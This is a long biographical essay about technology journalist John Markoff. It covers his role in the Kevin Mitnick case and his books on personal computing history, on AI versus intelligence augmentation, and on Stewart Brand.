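According to the letter to Littman, nobody discussed a book until 16 February 1995, the day after the arrest, when the literary agent John Brockman telephoned Markoff to propose one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Making an Arrest in Cyberspace* reported that by mid-March Hyperion had bought the book and Miramax the film rights. Salon's *Mitnick's Malice, Shimomura's Chivalry*, a review of three books about the case, cites trade reports of a joint advance of around $700,000 for Markoff and Shimomura, with film and game deals bringing their total near $2 million. Platt thought Markoff must have made well over half a million dollars from portraying Mitnick as an enemy of society.

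If the letter's date is right, Markoff hadn't already arranged a book when he went to Raleigh. He also doesn't seem to have been trying to make money from Mitnick before then. When Playboy proposed an article about the fugitive after July 1994, he passed the job to Littman. But he had already written one book about Mitnick and could have guessed that a capture would be worth another book.

Markoff told Salon in December 1995 that he was "conflicted out" and would write nothing more about the case for the Times. But Brockman called on the day the Times published Markoff's report of the arrest, so the first-person article that his editors requested after that report probably appeared after the call. A stricter rule would have stopped him from writing about the case as soon as he began to consider the offer.

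Markoff had little control over the film. When Miramax sent him a press release that called Shimomura "The James Bond of Cyberspace", he suggested Sherlock Holmes instead. The company replied that nobody knew who Sherlock Holmes was.

According to Poulsen's *Mitnick movie comes to the US* (2004), early scripts for the film made Mitnick violent and possibly homicidal, and his supporters protested outside Miramax's New York offices in July 1998. In the finished film, Shimomura has to stop Mitnick from getting a program that can cause blackouts and scramble air traffic control. It opened in French cinemas in March 2000 and went straight to DVD in the United States in September 2004. Mitnick complained that it showed him doing things he never did. Markoff agreed, telling the San Francisco Chronicle in 2000 that it was "a fundamentally dishonest movie."

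### The overheard call and Littman's e-mail

While Markoff was in the van, the listeners picked up a conversation, and he recognized the voice of Eric Corley, a friend of Mitnick and the editor of the hacker magazine 2600. *Takedown* reports the conversation. Corley told Garfinkel that Markoff and Shimomura had violated his privacy, and he was especially annoyed that neither was a law enforcement officer.

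Markoff replied that the law didn't protect the call because the caller was using a stolen cellular number. Lance Rose, a lawyer who specialized in computers, told Garfinkel that Markoff and Shimomura should have had access to such calls only if they were acting for Sprint or the government. Shimomura could argue that he was, and he said the Justice Department had told him that an exception for companies investigating fraud covered his work. That argument is harder for Markoff to make, because he insisted that he was there only to observe. Even if Markoff could lawfully listen, he didn't have to print what Corley said.

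Littman similarly objected that Markoff, a competitor on the same story, had gained access to his private communications with a source. While monitoring the intruder at The Well, Shimomura had seen him get into Littman's account and send a message from it. *Takedown* mentions the message but doesn't reveal its contents.

Markoff thought Littman's own conduct was "the bigger ethical issue". He said Littman had known for a long time that Mitnick was inside The Well's computers and had done nothing about it. Littman said he had told The Well, but Markoff said the company had no record of this. Littman had a source to protect, but The Well's customers were having their mail read. Lile Elam, a friend of Markoff and Shimomura, also accused Littman of persuading people to talk in confidence and then printing what they said.

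### What later evidence settled

In March 1999 Mitnick pleaded guilty to seven federal charges of wire fraud, computer fraud and illegal interception. He admitted stealing software from Motorola, Novell, Fujitsu, Sun Microsystems and other companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Kevin Mitnick Sentenced to Nearly Four Years in Prison* (1999). He also admitted stealing e-mail and altering computers at the University of Southern California, where he stored programs he had taken.

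The plea supports Markoff's 1994 report that Mitnick was after telephone makers' software. It doesn't support the word "vandalize", because none of these admissions involves damaging anything. The cost of the crimes is less clear. Prosecutors put it in the millions of dollars, and the judge rejected Mitnick's argument that this was overstated. But she ordered him to repay only about $4,125, because she expected him to earn little. The press release called him "the most wanted computer criminal in United States history." Markoff's label was five years old by then, so the prosecutors' use of it doesn't show that it was accurate in 1994.

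For years, Mitnick denied having broken into Shimomura's computer. Jeff Goodell, who wrote the third book about the case, told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that Mitnick was almost certainly not the person who did it. But in his 2011 memoir, *Ghost in the Wires*, Mitnick says he took part. In an excerpt titled *How to Become the Most Wanted Hacker in the World*, he says that an Israeli hacker he knew as JSZ got in first, on Christmas Day, and told him by telephone. Mitnick then joined in, and they began copying Shimomura's files. He says he had also got into Shimomura's system about a year earlier.

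Markoff and Shimomura had therefore found one of the right people, but he wasn't the lone mastermind that many news reports described. *Takedown* was open about his accomplice, JSZ. It printed conversations between the two hackers, which The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer thought made Mitnick look like JSZ's dupe.

Mitnick died in July 2023. The Associated Press obituary, published in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette as *Pioneering hacker Kevin Mitnick, FBI-wanted felon turned security guru, dead at 59* (2023), said that exaggerated stories about him had sometimes fuelled hysteria, and that many people thought prosecutors had been overzealous. It attributed the complaint about the Times to "some sympathizers" and didn't mention Markoff. In a passage reproduced in giga.law's *Kevin Mitnick, Once Called 'Most Wanted Computer Outlaw,' Dies*, the Times's own obituary said that the paper had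 described Mitnick in 1995 as "the nation's most wanted computer outlaw". The Times obituary also reported that he had wiretapped the FBI agents pursuing him, which he had denied twenty years earlier.

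## What do his later books and his Stanford fellowship say about people and machines?

Markoff followed *Takedown* with *What the Dormouse Said* (Markoff, 2005), a history of the area where he grew up. It traced personal computing to two laboratories near Stanford and the counterculture around them. He returned to the same laboratories ten years later in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book about robots and AI. By then he was mainly interested in the choice between building machines that help people and machines that replace them, which he thought the laboratories' founders had left to every later designer.

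### Two laboratories and a counterculture

In the early 1960s John McCarthy founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), and Douglas Engelbart started the Augmentation Research Center at the nearby Stanford Research Institute. The Pentagon paid for both. McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to build a machine that could do whatever a person could, and he thought it would take about ten years. Engelbart, who invented the mouse in 1964, wanted computers to make people better at solving problems, especially in groups.

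IFTF's *What the Dormouse Said*, a review on the blog of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, explains how Markoff connects these laboratories to the personal computer. Engineers could see that chips were steadily getting cheaper and more powerful, so they designed for computers that nobody could yet afford. The two laboratories worked out what such computers might do and made a generation of engineers want their own. Meanwhile, people in the counterculture began to think of computers as tools for activism and personal growth. In the 1970s, veterans of both laboratories moved to Xerox PARC, while antiwar activists and engineers met at the Homebrew Computer Club, which gave rise to about two dozen companies, including Apple.

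Markoff discussed the book on The Well in June 2005, in a conversation posted as *John Markoff, WHAT THE DORMOUSE SAID* (Royaltey, 2005). He had chosen three people to represent the worlds that met around Stanford. Engelbart represented the research. Myron Stolaroff, head of strategic planning at the tape-recorder company Ampex, had come to believe that LSD could make people more creative and set up a group in Menlo Park to study the idea. Almost 400 people took the drug there, including Engelbart and many other engineers and scientists. The third was Fred Moore, a draft resister who had protested alone at Berkeley against compulsory military training more than four years before the Free Speech Movement, and who later co-founded Homebrew. Markoff, a former antiwar activist himself, thought Moore's values lived on in open-source software.

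Neither laboratory built a personal computer, and both founders dismissed the idea. When the Homebrew Computer Club started in 1975, McCarthy offered SAIL for its third meeting. He also advertised in the club's newsletter for people to form a different club, whose members would share time on one large computer.

This supports the most serious objection to the book, which comes from a reader who enjoyed it. Laboratorium's blog post *What the Dormouse Said* (2006) argues that Markoff confuses having a computer to yourself with having better ways to work with one. It cites the historian Paul Ceruzzi, who argued that the first personal computers also grew out of minicomputers, the smaller and cheaper machines that companies had begun to buy instead of mainframes. It also criticizes Markoff for largely ignoring the command line, where a user types instructions instead of pointing at things.

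The objection is a good one. The mouse didn't become a mass consumer product until about twenty years after Engelbart invented it, and by then many people already owned an Apple II or a Commodore 64, which they controlled by typing. Markoff's history explains the origins of the later Macintosh much better than it explains those machines. But he counts cheaper chips among the causes, so he isn't claiming that the counterculture was enough.

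The counterculture's influence is harder to judge. Roger Lowenstein, reviewing the book for the Times, called Stewart Brand's Whole Earth Catalog "perfectly useless", which astonished Markoff. He replied on The Well that Alan Kay, a leading designer at PARC, had told the librarian there to order every book the catalog mentioned. Kay's request shows that the counterculture reached the people who designed the computers, but they might have designed similar machines without it. In *Cultural roots of personal computing* (Horning, 2005), a participant in some of these events accepted Markoff's main thesis but thought he overrated Homebrew.

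### AI and IA

After years of covering computer security, Markoff felt he had written the same story too many times. He told Robohub in *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016) that he turned to AI and robotics because they seemed to be making more progress. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in August 2015, takes its title from a poem by Richard Brautigan, and Markoff liked its note of irony.

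In the book, McCarthy and Engelbart stand for two traditions, artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligence augmentation (IA). Markoff thought they had produced two research communities that hardly spoke to each other. *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (Perkowitz, 2016), a review of the book, highlights a paradox that Markoff saw: a tool that makes people's minds more powerful can also replace them. Markoff had reported a clear example in his work on white-collar automation. Software that searched legal documents could do the reading better than paralegals who charged $35 an hour and lawyers who charged $400. Software that helps each lawyer do more may also reduce the number of lawyers a firm needs.

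The worry is older than either laboratory. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wrote to American labour leaders to warn that software-controlled machines might destroy their members' jobs. McCarthy disliked Wiener, thought him a bombastic bore, and said he had coined "artificial intelligence" to keep his own work separate. Markoff also tells the story of a 1951 memo in which William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, proposed an "automatic trainable robot." When the roboticist Rodney Brooks showed it to his employees more than sixty years later, they couldn't guess when it had been written, because it read like a description of the robot they were selling.

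Markoff's answer to the paradox is that the outcome depends on designers. In a 2015 interview, he told Todd Bishop of the technology news site GeekWire that machines were not designing themselves and would not do so "in our lifetime." He said a hammer with a couple of billion transistors in it was still a hammer. In an essay from the same year, *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* (Markoff, 2015), he wanted designers to build programs that would act like a musical accompanist rather than a servant, because he thought servants were dangerous for the people they served. He wrote that the Romans had let their Greek slaves think for them until those in power couldn't think for themselves, and he suspected that drivers who relied on GPS were already losing their sense of direction.

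This relies heavily on people who usually work for someone else. When Bishop asked about Amazon's warehouses, Markoff said the economics of the supply chain would "ultimately push people out of the process." If that is right, an engineer at Amazon who preferred IA would have little say. Markoff's hopeful example was Alex Vardakostas, a young entrepreneur in San Francisco who was building a machine to make hamburgers. Vardakostas planned to employ people to serve the food for no more than two years each and to support their schooling during that time. He could choose to do that because he owned the company.

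Perkowitz, a physicist who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, admired its account of the people behind AI but found it less scientifically detailed than a shorter book by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. He thought both books raised more questions than they answered. He also classed Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as IA and Google's self-driving car as a machine that displaces people. The division is not so clear, because speech recognition could both help an iPhone's owner and replace someone in a call centre. Markoff expected talking machines to take over much telephone work, such as sales and technical support.

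### Toyota's guardian angel

Markoff's favourite example of IA was a car. In September 2015 Toyota announced that it would spend $50 million over five years on research with MIT and Stanford. Toyota wanted a person, not software, to drive. The software would watch like a "guardian angel" and step in when the driver made a mistake. Part of the money went to SAIL, which still has the name of McCarthy's laboratory.

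The label doesn't seem to fit at first, because software that corrects a driver briefly takes control of the car. To do this safely, it has to detect the road, predict what other people will do and make better decisions than the driver. A self-driving car needs the same abilities, so in this case AI and IA are the same kind of technology.

Google and Toyota gave the driver very different jobs. Google had let employees commute in its self-driving cars, expecting them to take the wheel when the software couldn't handle something. Cameras and sensors showed that they got distracted, and some fell asleep. Google concluded that it couldn't solve this "hand-off problem" and built a small car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Toyota reversed the roles, so that the person was always driving and the machine had to be ready to take over. This arrangement is more sensible because computers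 don't fall asleep.

Markoff knew how little time a human supervisor might have to react. He was once riding through Arizona in Stanley, Stanford's robot car, when its sensors detected a branch. The car left the road and ended up in a bush between two piles of boulders before Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, could hit the emergency button.

His prediction about driverless cars was much less accurate. Bishop, whose four-year-old daughter would start driving in twelve years, asked how likely she was to be riding in a fully autonomous vehicle then. "This is controversial but my sense is zero," Markoff said. He made exceptions for places like a campus or a retirement community, and thought Google's slow little car might work in a city centre. In May 2024, three years before Bishop's daughter would start driving, he wrote in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024) that cars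 without human drivers were "a routine sight" in San Francisco. His exception for city centres partly covers this, but his estimate of zero was still too low.

### Self-aware machines, autonomous machines and jobs

Markoff's best-known article on AI risk, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), is less alarming than its headline. It reports on a private meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, on the California coast. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft organized the meeting for AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, and chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The article dates the meeting to 25 February, but AAAI's page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, gives 21 and 22 February.

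Most attendees at Asilomar doubted that a single superintelligent machine would take control, or that intelligence would emerge by itself from the internet. They worried more about lost jobs, criminals using a synthetic voice that could pass for a person, and robots that could kill without a human decision. They thought such robots already existed or soon would. Markoff later told Robohub that he had been "really a messenger in that case" and that the group's final report was an anticlimax.

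Six years later, he gave more of his own view. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), he answered warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates by previewing a robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robots would have an hour to do eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle and clearing debris, that a person could probably finish in less than ten minutes. Human operators would guide them over a wireless link that sometimes became very slow. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest and soon afterwards took charge of Toyota's research, told Markoff that machines had become much better at perception but had improved little at cognition, which includes planning.

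After the final that June, Whitman College's magazine interviewed Markoff, a former student, for *Rise of the Robots*. He said that the machines could walk and keep their balance on uneven ground, but that most had failed. The following January, he told Robohub that most of them couldn't even open a door. He also said that systems for reasoning were "still making baby steps", and compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon.

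Both remarks are now dated. In his 2024 essay, Markoff wrote that computing was close to what McCarthy had set out to build. He mentioned a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in the most powerful language models, but added that nobody knew how to make chatbots invent facts less often.

The contest was in any case a poor test of reasoning. Markoff points out in his article that the simplest tasks for people, such as taking a coin out of a pocket, are the hardest for machines. We may therefore learn very little about how well software can think from a robot that falls over at a door. When Bishop asked about the chance of self-aware machines by 2045, Markoff answered, "Absolutely zero." This is his firmest prediction, and it is still unresolved.

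Markoff distinguished self-awareness from autonomy, by which he meant machines making decisions that people used to make. He thought autonomy was already spreading, "from the workplace to weapons", and that society should discuss it whether or not the machines were conscious. For that reason he supported the Future of Life Institute, a Musk-backed group that campaigns on the risks of AI, even though he doubted its forecasts. He thought its talk of "existential risks" was partly to blame for the newspaper stories about killer robots, though his own article's headline mentioned the Terminator.

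Markoff became less certain that machines would take people's jobs. He started out in 2010 expecting what he called a "jobpocalypse", and he was still fairly sure that robots would replace workers when he wrote "Skilled Work, Without the Worker" in 2012. He later told Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, that he feared robots would cause social disruption in China. Kahneman told Markoff that he didn't get it, because China's workforce was about to shrink and the robots would come "just in time."

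Markoff started to distrust predictions that treated the workforce as fixed. An Oxford study had rated manicurists as 98 percent likely to lose their work to machines, which he thought was absurd. He told Bishop that a machine could already make a latte as well as a barista, but people went to Starbucks partly for the human contact. He also rejected the popular comparison between Kodak, which had employed 140,000 people, and Instagram, which had 13 programmers. Kodak's rival Fuji had survived the same change, and Instagram depended on an internet that had created millions of other jobs. None of this shows that the next wave of automation will be harmless, and Markoff didn't say it did. He told Robohub that after reading the economists, he felt he knew less than when he started.

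In his 2024 essay for a magazine published by the consulting firm Roland Berger, Markoff revised the distinction between AI and IA. He thought they might be merging into "some strange amalgam of the two" now that people could talk to computers in ordinary language. He was less worried about extinction than about companies using chatbots to manipulate customers and about people losing the ability to manage without AI. He wanted a clear line between human and machine, and connections to AI that people could remove. For chatbots, he changed Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "trust, but verify," to "verify, but never trust."

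He discussed AI and risk again in a February 2025 podcast, *On Steve Jobs, Drugs, AI, Risk and the Enduring Magic of Silicon Valley* (Podchaser, 2025). An undated post on Lever Talent's company blog, *Perspectives of an AI Legend*, quotes him as saying he worries most about whether people will use AI to "dumb down the human species" or to make it more intelligent. He had written something similar about the Romans and GPS in 2015.

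### Ageing, Stewart Brand and Stanford

In September 2017 Markoff became one of 38 fellows at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), according to CASBS. The Berggruen Institute, a foundation-backed research organization in Los Angeles, funded five of the fellowships, including his. That November he spoke about AI and automation at a public event there with two other fellows, Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA, and Tenzin Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk who ran an ethics programme at MIT.

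The Berggruen Institute (2017) announced only the first of his two projects, on AI and robots in the care of old people and whether technology could relieve their isolation. It followed from *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he had called the idea of robot caregivers "disturbing" and suggested using IA to help human carers instead. He still wouldn't have let one of the DARPA robots near his grandmother, but Kahneman's point about ageing populations had since made him take the shortage of workers more seriously.

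The project has little visible output. The magazine Noema lists an essay from 18 October 2017 in which he argues for using AI to help old people stay independent for longer. It appeared about a month after he arrived at CASBS, so it probably reflects his earlier thinking more than his year there. None of his books is about ageing. His own paradox also applies to the proposal, because a device that helps someone live alone could give relatives and care services a reason to visit less.

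The second project, a biography of Stewart Brand, took much longer. Markoff says on his website that he left the Times to write it. The Computer History Museum announced the book in December 2016 as a life of Brand and a cultural history of northern California in the days of the Whole Earth Catalog. Penguin Press published *Whole Earth: The Many Lives of Stewart Brand* in March 2022. Markoff had introduced Brand in the opening of *What the Dormouse Said* as someone who connected the drug culture, the activists and the computer researchers, so the biography expanded a story he had begun almost twenty years earlier.

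Sean Speer called the biography "fascinating" when he interviewed Markoff for the Canadian website The Hub. Interviewers' introductions are usually kind, so his praise is weak evidence of what critics thought of the book. The two discussed Brand's influence on Silicon Valley and his "eco-pragmatism", a form of environmentalism that welcomes technologies many other environmentalists oppose.

The museum had created a historian post for Markoff. He started in January 2017, a few months before the fellowship, and his job was to write, do research, interview speakers on stage and add to a collection of more than 800 oral histories. After the fellowship he became a research affiliate at CASBS, working on projects about AI and the future of work.

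He became a fellow of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in 2018. Sources differ on his title since then. His website lists him as a Distinguished Fellow, the Computer History Museum as a writer in residence, and Stanford HAI as a network affiliate. The HAI page still describes the Brand biography as unfinished, so it was written before 2022 and may be out of date.
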